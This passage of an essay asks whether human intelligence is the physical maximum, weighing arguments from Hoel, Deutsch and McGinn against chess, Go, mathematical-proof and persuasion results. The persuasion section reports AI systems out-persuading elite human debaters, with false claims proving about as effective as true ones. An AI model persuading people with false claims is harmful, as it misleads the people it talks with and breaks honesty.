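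AISafety.info makes the same reply about the version of the theorem that covers learning and prediction, which holds only over all theoretically possible sequences. Nearly all of those sequences are noise. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 1,000 binary digits but fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ descriptions of 900 digits or less, so fewer than one sequence in 10²⁹ has a description at least 10% shorter. Sentences, melodies and photographs belong to that minority, which is why their files can be compressed. Any predictor that guesses all 1,000 digits gets 500 right on average over all sequences, so it can beat that average by at most 500 on any one sequence. Even if it guessed every digit correctly in the minority with patterns, it would fall short of 500 on the other sequences by an average of less than 10⁻²⁶ of a correct guess.

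If the theorem ruled out minds more intelligent than ours, it would also rule out humans being more intelligent than lizards. Averaged over every possible problem, a person does no better than a lizard or a coin toss. No strategy can dominate another over all possible problems, because one that was never worse and sometimes better would have a higher average. Yet, as a reader commented under Hoel's essay, humans are still better than lizards at a huge variety of problems.

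Hoel acknowledges that the theorem ignores how likely each problem is to arise, and he does not want to rely on it directly. He instead proposes a broader principle, that getting better at some things makes a system worse at others. He supports this mainly by analogy with organisms. One can define a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than the best-adapted species there, but it would have to withstand more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade, and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He thinks no such organism is possible, and that a superintelligence is impossible for the same reason, because no one system could play perfect Go, tell a funny story, bluff at poker and factor enormous numbers.

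He is surely right about the superorganism. But it has to beat every specialist at its own speciality, while a mind that dominated humans would only have to beat humans, who are not the best possible at most of what they do. The same reader adds that a system can be useless at everything, so getting better at one thing doesn't always require getting worse at another. Trade-offs become unavoidable only at the boundary of what is possible, where any further gain requires a loss elsewhere. Humans might be far inside that boundary. The mind that scored 6 and 6 could be on it and face severe trade-offs, yet still do better than a human at both tasks.

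Hoel's principle would therefore support a human maximum only if humans were already on the boundary. The trade-offs Hills and Hertwig describe between attention, memory and other abilities suggest the human brain may be near a boundary for brains with its energy supply and number of cells. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to both Kelly and Hoel, argues that such trade-offs come from organic brains and need not limit intelligence in general.

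Some of Hoel's evidence is also out of date. His original essay cited experiments in which no game-playing program did well across a range of fairly similar video games. In a later note, he accepts that single systems now do very well at many tasks, and he expects machines with general abilities equal to ours within his lifetime, though he still rejects superintelligence. A reply in the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective that appears to be his distinguishes superintelligence from merely superhuman intelligence, and calls Einstein superhuman compared with many people who have lived. On that reading, he is arguing against something close to omniscience, and his argument leaves plenty of room for intelligence above the human level.

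The same comment includes a joke about someone who wants a sledgehammer that also opens wine. They could strap a corkscrew to it, then keep adding tools until it did everything, but it would be a very bad sledgehammer because the extra weight and awkward shape would get in the way of every swing. An unused skill interferes less with a mind's other abilities. A surgeon who learns Portuguese does not operate worse as a result, at least until memory or practice time runs short.

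### Machines larger than people

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies such objections by using them to argue that no machine can be larger than a person. The paper is dated 1 April, and its authors include Tegmark and Sandberg.

One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because nobody has said whether it refers to height, volume, weight, or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". On this argument, any future machine will surely be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others, just as lamp posts already exceed us only in narrow dimensions. Another argument is that no machine could be larger than that machine and a human together, so machines can only supplement human largeness.

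The existence of many measures makes some comparisons indeterminate, but not all of them. A container ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than any person, so we can call it larger without choosing a measure. The second argument also fails, because the ship alone is larger than a sailor even though the ship with the sailor on board is slightly larger still.

The parody shows that these forms of argument are invalid, since they lead from true premises to an absurd conclusion. It does not show that the same conclusion is false about minds, and size is an unusually easy case. Doubling every length of an object quadruples its surface area and multiplies its volume by eight, so measures of size rise together as a matter of geometry. No comparable law makes memory, judgement and imagination rise together, and Hills and Hertwig found cases where one ability rises as another falls. Size also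 has no perfect score, whereas a player of draughts can reach one. Finally, everybody already knew that some things are larger than people, but testing the equivalent claim about minds requires comparing performances task by task.

### People as universal explainers

Deutsch accepts that minds can differ, but he thinks all the differences that matter come from a single threshold, the ability to create and understand explanations. He calls any system with this ability a person, whether it is a human, an alien or an artificial intelligence. Chickens and chimpanzees are below the threshold. He sees no higher threshold, because a person can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain.

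He bases this on universality. In 1936 Turing described a machine that could imitate any other machine of the same general kind, given a coded description of it to follow. Such a machine needs no new parts for a new task, only a new program. In the Waking Up podcast's *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), Deutsch told Harris that this is the only mode of computation available to physical objects. His argument runs roughly as follows:

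1. An explanation is a kind of information, and understanding it is a way of processing information.
2. With the right program, and enough time and memory, a universal computer can process information in any way that any physical object can.
3. A human brain is a universal computer.
4. So, apart from differences in speed and memory, humans can understand whatever any other mind can understand.

Deutsch adds that people can extend their speed and memory. They have done so for thousands of years with language and writing, they now use computers, and they may one day use implants. If an alien's explanation needed more memory than a brain has, people could add memory.

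On the Dwarkesh Podcast, David Deutsch considers an objection from the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees suggests that just as apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics, humans might be unable to comprehend alien concepts that depend on special hardware, however much memory we added. Deutsch replies that any such hardware would itself be a computer. It would connect to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals, so an artificial device that produced the same signals would do the same job.

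Kelly's target is the idea of copying human thought in silicon, but his objection also raises a difficulty for step 2. The claim that computers are equivalent assumes unlimited memory and time, and no real computer has either. Two systems made of different materials will not be equivalent "in real time". Suppose a processor carries out a billion simple steps a second. A person with pencil and paper could run the same program, but at one step a second, without sleeping, they would need about 32 years to repeat one second of the processor's work and 114,000 years to repeat an hour of it.

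Deutsch knows that universality doesn't guarantee speed. He mentions the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, as one with cases that nobody could solve within the age of the universe. The problem also shows that universality has no bearing on who will find a good method. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips, and one method checks them all. Another, which mathematicians published in 1962, builds up the best route from the best partial routes and needs only about 4 × 10⁸ steps, over 100 million times fewer. Any universal computer can run either method, so the difference between a good solver and a bad one is whether it has found the second.

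Deutsch's own account of history shows that being able to follow any explanation in principle does not determine who finds one in a lifetime. He says that humans have existed for between 50,000 and 200,000 years, and that for most of that time nothing improved because people had the wrong culture, though they had the capacity to do everything we do now. He may be right that culture was the cause. Still, every one of those people was a universal explainer in his sense, and hardly any of them found an explanation that changed how people lived.

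Harris challenged Deutsch with a thought experiment in which a plague in 1850 kills everyone with an IQ above 100, and all the survivors' descendants have IQs of 100. Harris thought these descendants would never have come up with the theory of computation, and so would never have learned that they were universal. Deutsch rejected the premise because he regards IQ as a kind of knowledge, not a property of the hardware. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he allowed that hardware matters when someone has brain damage or exhausts the available speed or memory, but attributed other differences between people to something like software. The theory of computation does not imply this strong claim about biology. Chalmers's reply to Bringsjord, that mice, apes and Einstein may all be in the same computational class, applies here too.

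Deutsch guesses that a chimpanzee's brain has enough memory to hold a human intellect, but that teaching could not put one there. He thinks it would take intricate changes to individual neurons. If he is right, a brain can have enough memory for something and still be unable to learn it. He gives no comparable reason to be sure that humans could learn everything a better-organised mind knows through ordinary teaching. Some explanations might require similar changes to our neurons. We would then understand them, but only with a brain in a different physical configuration.

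The same goes for implants. If a person with a faster brain and more memory can solve problems that no ordinary person can solve in time, then something more intelligent than an unaided human is physically possible. Anyone who believes that human intelligence is the maximum has to deny that possibility. Harris imagined artificial minds no cleverer than us but a million times as fast, which would do about 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch replied that people could use the same technology to keep up. With this reply he disputes that people would be left behind but concedes that such speeds may be possible.

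The parody also includes a version of the universality argument: humans can stand on chairs, put on thick sweaters or climb onto one another's shoulders, and have built human towers 12 metres high, so they can be of any size and no machine could ever be larger than a human. The flaw is that this argument counts aids such as chairs for humans but not for machines. Similarly, if people may use computers, other minds may use them too. But the analogy is partly unfair to Deutsch. A person who learns calculus understands more than before, whereas a person who stands on a chair has not grown. Universality also rests on a theorem, unlike the claim that humans can be of any size.

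Deutsch's view therefore implies that humans are at the maximum only in the range of things they could understand given unlimited time and memory, and that every other universal explainer is equal to them in this respect. If intelligence also includes solving problems before a deadline, humans could still be far below the maximum.

### Truths that humans might never grasp

Some philosophers hold nearly the opposite view, that there are truths human minds cannot reach. Colin McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot give it a grasp of that property. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) gives three conditions for this. The obstacle must lie in the mind, so our inability to observe anything beyond the visible universe does not count, since any creature in our position would face it. The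 obstacle must also be one of principle, not a shortage of time or money. And it must be complete, so that the mind can never arrive at the true theory.

McGinn thinks that humans are closed in this sense to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness, and to the truth about free will and the self. He believes that an entirely natural explanation of consciousness exists. But he conjectures that humans can understand a thing only by analysing it into basic elements that combine according to laws, and that consciousness can't be understood this way.

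*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes related views. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can solve in principle, from mysteries, which are beyond the mental faculty people use to do science. He regards it as a truism, for anyone who accepts modern biology, that humans have such limits. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argues that any finite mind, evolved or not, has some built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think".

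Closure does not establish that something could be more intelligent than humans. Perhaps another mind could reach a truth that we cannot, but the laws of nature might permit only minds that are closed to the same truth. A mind that did understand consciousness might also be closed to something that humans grasp easily. McGinn's view lends some support to this possibility, because he holds that the problems that defeat us are not harder in themselves, just badly suited to our way of thinking. The two minds would then be like the human and the squirrel, with neither dominating the other. If Fodor is right that every mind is closed to something, no mind is the highest in the sense of being able to think every thought, but that leaves open where humans rank.

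Vlerick and Boudry doubt that McGinn has shown even that humans are closed to the truths he names. His evidence is mostly about bewilderment, such as how "the head spins in theoretical disarray" when people think about consciousness and the brain. Vlerick and Boudry distinguish failing to find a true theory from failing to grasp intuitively a theory one already has. For example, physicists predict the results of quantum experiments very accurately, yet Richard Feynman remarked that nobody understands quantum mechanics.

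Geometry gives a clearer example. Nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, the way they picture a cube. But a cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ × n!/(k!(n − k)!) parts of dimension k, so a tesseract has 16 corners, 32 edges, 24 square faces and 8 cubes. A student can work this out in a minute and be certain of it without picturing anything.

Boudry and colleagues add that arguments for closure usually concern a single unaided brain. People cannot sense X-rays or gravitational waves, but they detect both with instruments that turn them into something visible or audible. Writing extends memory, mathematics lets people represent what they cannot imagine, and groups of scientists understand things that no member fully understands. No scientist could model the climate in their head. Since people can combine these aids and keep inventing new ones, Boudry and colleagues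 see no definite limit to what humans can understand. They compare human thought to a universal computer and animal thought to an adding machine.

In an article for The Conversation, Maarten Boudry imagines alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. They might have reported that humans had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects in low gravity, so they would never understand the curvature of space-time. The report would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. Boudry also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who finds the comparison with animals misleading. A dog will never find out whether there is a largest prime number, but it cannot understand the question either, whereas McGinn's mysteries are questions that people understand but cannot answer.

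These replies work well against confident claims that a particular problem is insoluble. Boudry and colleagues argue that anyone who makes such a claim has to show that no possible combination of tools would help, including tools nobody has invented. The replies are weaker as evidence that there are no closed truths. A list of solved problems cannot include any that humans are unable to solve, so its length shows only that the aliens were too pessimistic. Dennett's observation has a similar gap, because the truths furthest beyond us may be ones we cannot ask about, just as the dog cannot ask about primes. Vlerick and Boudry accept that they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, not that the human mind is open to everything.

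Even if people can reach any truth with tools, a mind that reached it sooner or with fewer tools would be more intelligent by the ordinary standard. Boudry and colleagues expect reaching the limits of inquiry to feel like sinking into a swamp, where each advance takes more effort than the last but no point is strictly the end. How much further a better mind would get depends on how quickly the effort rises. Suppose the first discovery in a field takes one year of thinking, and each later one takes twice as long as the last. In 1,023 years, a human community would make 10 discoveries, while a community that thought 1,000 times as fast would make about 20.

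## Tasks on which other physical systems outperform the best humans

Some physical systems already beat every human at certain mental tasks. Whatever exists is physically possible, so humans are not the maximum for those tasks, however improbable such systems seemed beforehand. These examples are stronger evidence than any argument from probability, which would depend on disputable assumptions about how to count possible minds and how well natural selection searched among them.

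The conclusion applies only to that task. It also requires a reliable way to tell who did better, which is easiest when the best possible performance is known.

### Perfect play in chess endgames

Every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. Nobody can calculate the result for most positions, but a computer can do so for positions with few pieces by working backwards from finished games. The player to move wins if at least one move leads to a position the opponent loses, and loses if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. The computer applies these rules repeatedly until it has found all the wins and losses, and the remaining positions are draws. The list of results is called a tablebase. The largest in 2016 covered seven pieces and took up over 100 terabytes.

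Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a six-piece tablebase to grade moves from about a million chess games between the world's strongest tournament players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Excluding positions that were already lost left 880,000 moves. They graded amateurs' moves in quick online games the same way.

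They measured the danger of a position by β, the share of its legal moves that are blunders. Someone moving at random would blunder with probability β. A simple model, in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, fits the real players quite well. It gives a blunder rate of

β / (c − (c − 1)β),

with c at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players.

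| Legal moves that are blunders | Random mover | Amateurs | Top tournament players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 38% | 8% |

A player with an independent 8% chance of blundering in each of 20 harder endgame positions would have only a 19% chance of making no mistakes, while the tablebase never makes one. Stronger players blunder less, but the improvement shrinks near the top. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of the moves were wrong than weak amateurs did when 30% were.

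A tablebase only looks up answers, so it is a poor candidate for intelligence. Chess engines have to search for good moves, and they also play far better than any person, although their moves are not guaranteed to be the best.

### Go

Nobody has solved Go on a full-sized board, so people can only estimate how far the best players are from perfect play. Professionals used to estimate the gap in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player places before the game starts. They commonly guessed that they would need three or four against a perfect opponent.

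In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself and beat the version that had beaten Lee 100–0. In 2018 another program, Fine Art, gave the Chinese champion Ke Jie a two-stone head start and still won.

A single handicap game is weak evidence, but it suggests that the best humans are at least two stones from perfect play, and more if the program plays imperfectly. The old guess of three or four stones may therefore have been about right. Professionals were more mistaken about what good play looks like. For generations they taught that invading a corner very early was usually a mistake, but they adopted the move after programs won with it.

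### New mathematics

Research is more open-ended than a game, where the rules define what counts as winning. In late 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

One was the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that turns vectors into vectors while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. For example, the rule (x, y) → (2x, 3y) keeps every point of the horizontal axis on that axis. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that with complex numbers and finitely many dimensions, every operator has an invariant line. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space in which lengths and angles make sense, similarly has a closed invariant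 subspace other than zero and the whole space.

In December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, found by an internal research version of its model Claude. The counterexample is an operator on ℓ², the space of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. According to Chip's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), the construction joins finite-dimensional spaces of increasing size, using nilpotent operators, which reduce every vector to zero if applied often enough. For instance, the rule (a, b, c) → (0, a, b) turns any triple into zeros after three applications. Small adjustments then allow the construction to pass to a limit in infinitely many dimensions. Each nilpotent piece has invariant subspaces, such as the triples that begin with 0. The difficulty is therefore to combine the pieces so that none of these subspaces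 remains invariant in the limit.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) recounts human work on the problem. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles may not be defined. In 2023 Enflo and, separately, Charles Neville posted papers arguing that every operator on a Hilbert space has one. The counterexample contradicts both papers, so Enflo reached the wrong conclusion despite knowing the problem as well as almost anyone.

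The other result concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables have far more terms, and NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* puts the number for a 13 × 13 table at over six billion. The determinant has a well-known shortcut. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, which specialists write as VP ≠ VNP. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another a few hours later.

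The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains Anthropic's stronger bound in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Computing the permanent of an n × n table by additions and multiplications takes at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) steps, where Ω hides a constant factor. If that constant is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, the bound equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). This power is 2 when n is 256, 3 when n is about 134 million, and grows without limit. An efficient method would take at most a fixed power of n steps, such as n³, so none exists. The number of steps needed may be far higher, since the best known methods take about 2ⁿ, as Aaronson (2026) points out in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

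Some mathematicians are less impressed by results of this kind. Anthropic's model Fable earlier found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomials. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, Andrew Blumberg remarks that there are a great many polynomials, and that checking them is hard for people but not for machines. That may be fair for a counterexample that fits in a short formula, but nobody could prove VP ≠ VNP by checking cases one at a time, because it rules out every efficient method for tables of every size.

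Machines' lead over people is also limited. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that many experts saw VP ≠ VNP as a prerequisite for settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Fortnow thinks that larger question "remains far out of reach for man or machine".

### Persuasion

Mathematics may suit machines unusually well. One explanation, in la diaria's *Ernesto Sábato, la inteligencia artificial y la matemática* (2026), is that mathematical errors are easy to detect, so a program can try millions of routes and quickly discard those that fail. An attempt to change someone's mind can't be checked so easily.

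In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policies by text with either an AI system or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems raised it by a further 4.6 points. In the main analysis, no individual human exceeded the AI average.

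In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

The advantage seems to come mostly from speed. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and reply length, their lead over the debaters, who had been coached by then, fell from 4.1 points to zero. Conversations with more checkable claims were also more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

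This is clear evidence that physical systems can beat the best humans at persuading people by text, but weaker evidence of greater intelligence. Composing 294 relevant words in a second is a mental feat no human can match, but overwhelming someone with claims, whether or not they are true, is not obviously a clever way to argue. The human debaters might also do better face to face, since they typed about 34 words a minute and people talk several times faster. Five to ten months later, the shift the AI had produced was down from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' shift from 7.3 to 0.4.

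### Contaminated tests and checked proofs

Landgrebe and Smith hold that no obtainable mathematical model could reproduce human intelligence, and they also distrust the test scores that people cite against them. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* they argue that benchmarks, the standard sets of problems for comparing models, no longer measure what they should. Models train on much of the web and may already have seen the answers. Developers also tune their models to the tests, and a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure (Goodhart's law).

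Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that a strong model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. When a later test designed to limit leaks of solutions was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the later test was also harder, and that a model may have an ability even if a bad test cannot establish it.

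The objection applies to many scores but not to the new proofs. Nobody had solved the invariant subspace problem, so the answer could not have leaked into the training data. The program Lean also checked whether every step in these proofs follows from the ones before, which Aaronson considers a much stricter standard than journals normally apply.

Proof checkers can have bugs, so it is sensible to use several that were written independently. The notes to Shapira's podcast episode *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027* mention a bug that let Lean accept a proof of a false statement. *Go Check Yourself* audited the invariant subspace proof with three checkers, and it passed all of them. The audit also deleted the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes the theorem false, and the proof then failed.

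A checker cannot verify that the formal statement means what readers think it means, so someone has to read the statement, which is far easier than reading the proof. The auditors read it and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces, not just the Banach spaces that Enflo and Read had already dealt with.

Part of the objection still holds. Companies announce the problems their systems solve but rarely say how many others the systems tried and failed to solve, so readers can't work out a success rate from the announcements. That rate matters to anyone who wants to rely on such a system, but it matters much less to the question of what is physically possible, because one success is enough to show that a task can be done.

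Landgrebe and Smith could also reply that mathematics has fixed rules, while they are concerned with a changing world. The distinction is reasonable, but they also predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training data, and the proofs are hard to reconcile with that prediction. The persuasion experiments also pose a problem for them, because Landgrebe and Smith list dialogue among the human capacities that no program can reproduce.

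### From tasks to intelligence

A system can beat everyone at a task and still have gaps within that task. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a Go program that was better than any human against normal play. He used a tactic that researchers had found by training another program to look for weaknesses. He slowly surrounded a large group of stones while distracting the program elsewhere on the board, a danger that a competent human opponent would have noticed.

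The mathematical results are uneven in a different way. La diaria reports that OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is 166 pages long and that no human has yet been able to understand it fully. James Maynard, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, said that people can learn little from it for now. A human mathematician who proved the same theorem could probably have explained why it was true. No single system produced all these results, either. The models that won at persuasion were not the research models that found the proofs, and none of them is the best at Go.

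The examples do not show that any existing machine is more intelligent than people overall, but they do support a more modest claim about whole minds. Suppose a person carries a device containing the endgame tablebase, which they can consult or ignore. Together, the person and the device are a physical system that is better at chess endgames than the unaided person and no worse at anything else. If a carried device seems like an unfair aid, one can suppose that it is implanted.

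Nobody would call a person a greater mind just because a device lets them play a few endgames perfectly. But the same reasoning applies to a device that finds proofs, and to one that does both, and as the range of tasks grows, it becomes harder to deny that the person and device together are more intelligent. Someone who thinks humans are the maximum could answer that the person and the device are separate, so their joint performance does not count.

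### One brain or ten thousand agents

Machines also raise the question of what to count as one system. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, a total of 880,000 hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 440 years of work, while a mathematician's career lasts perhaps 40. Comparing all those agents with one brain seems lopsided. Games allow a clearer comparison, because one copy of a good chess program on an ordinary laptop can beat the world champion.

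Giving the human tools makes the contest more even but harder to interpret. A person with a chess engine can play as well as the engine by copying its moves. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song recently found a faster method for computing the network of least total weight that links a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas, which they then checked and simplified. Crediting this result to humans with tools keeps humans at the top by definition, but the extra ability still came from matter outside their brains.

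These systems learned from human writing, and the mathematician Terence Tao stresses, la diaria reports, that they build on centuries of human definitions and theories. How a system acquired an ability affects who deserves credit, but not whether matter can have that ability. Human mathematicians learn from the same books, and a student who surpasses a teacher is still the better mathematician. AlphaGo Zero also reached its level without learning from any human games.

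The unit of comparison hardly matters for the claim that no physical configuration outperforms a single human brain, because a data centre running 10,000 agents is also a physical configuration, but it does matter for the claim that nothing could outperform humanity as a whole. Mathematicians may well have spent more than 440 years of combined work on the equations of fluid flow, but not as one coordinated team and not all on this exact question. Testing whether people could have matched the agents would require giving a few thousand mathematicians the same problem and the same number of hours, which nobody has tried.
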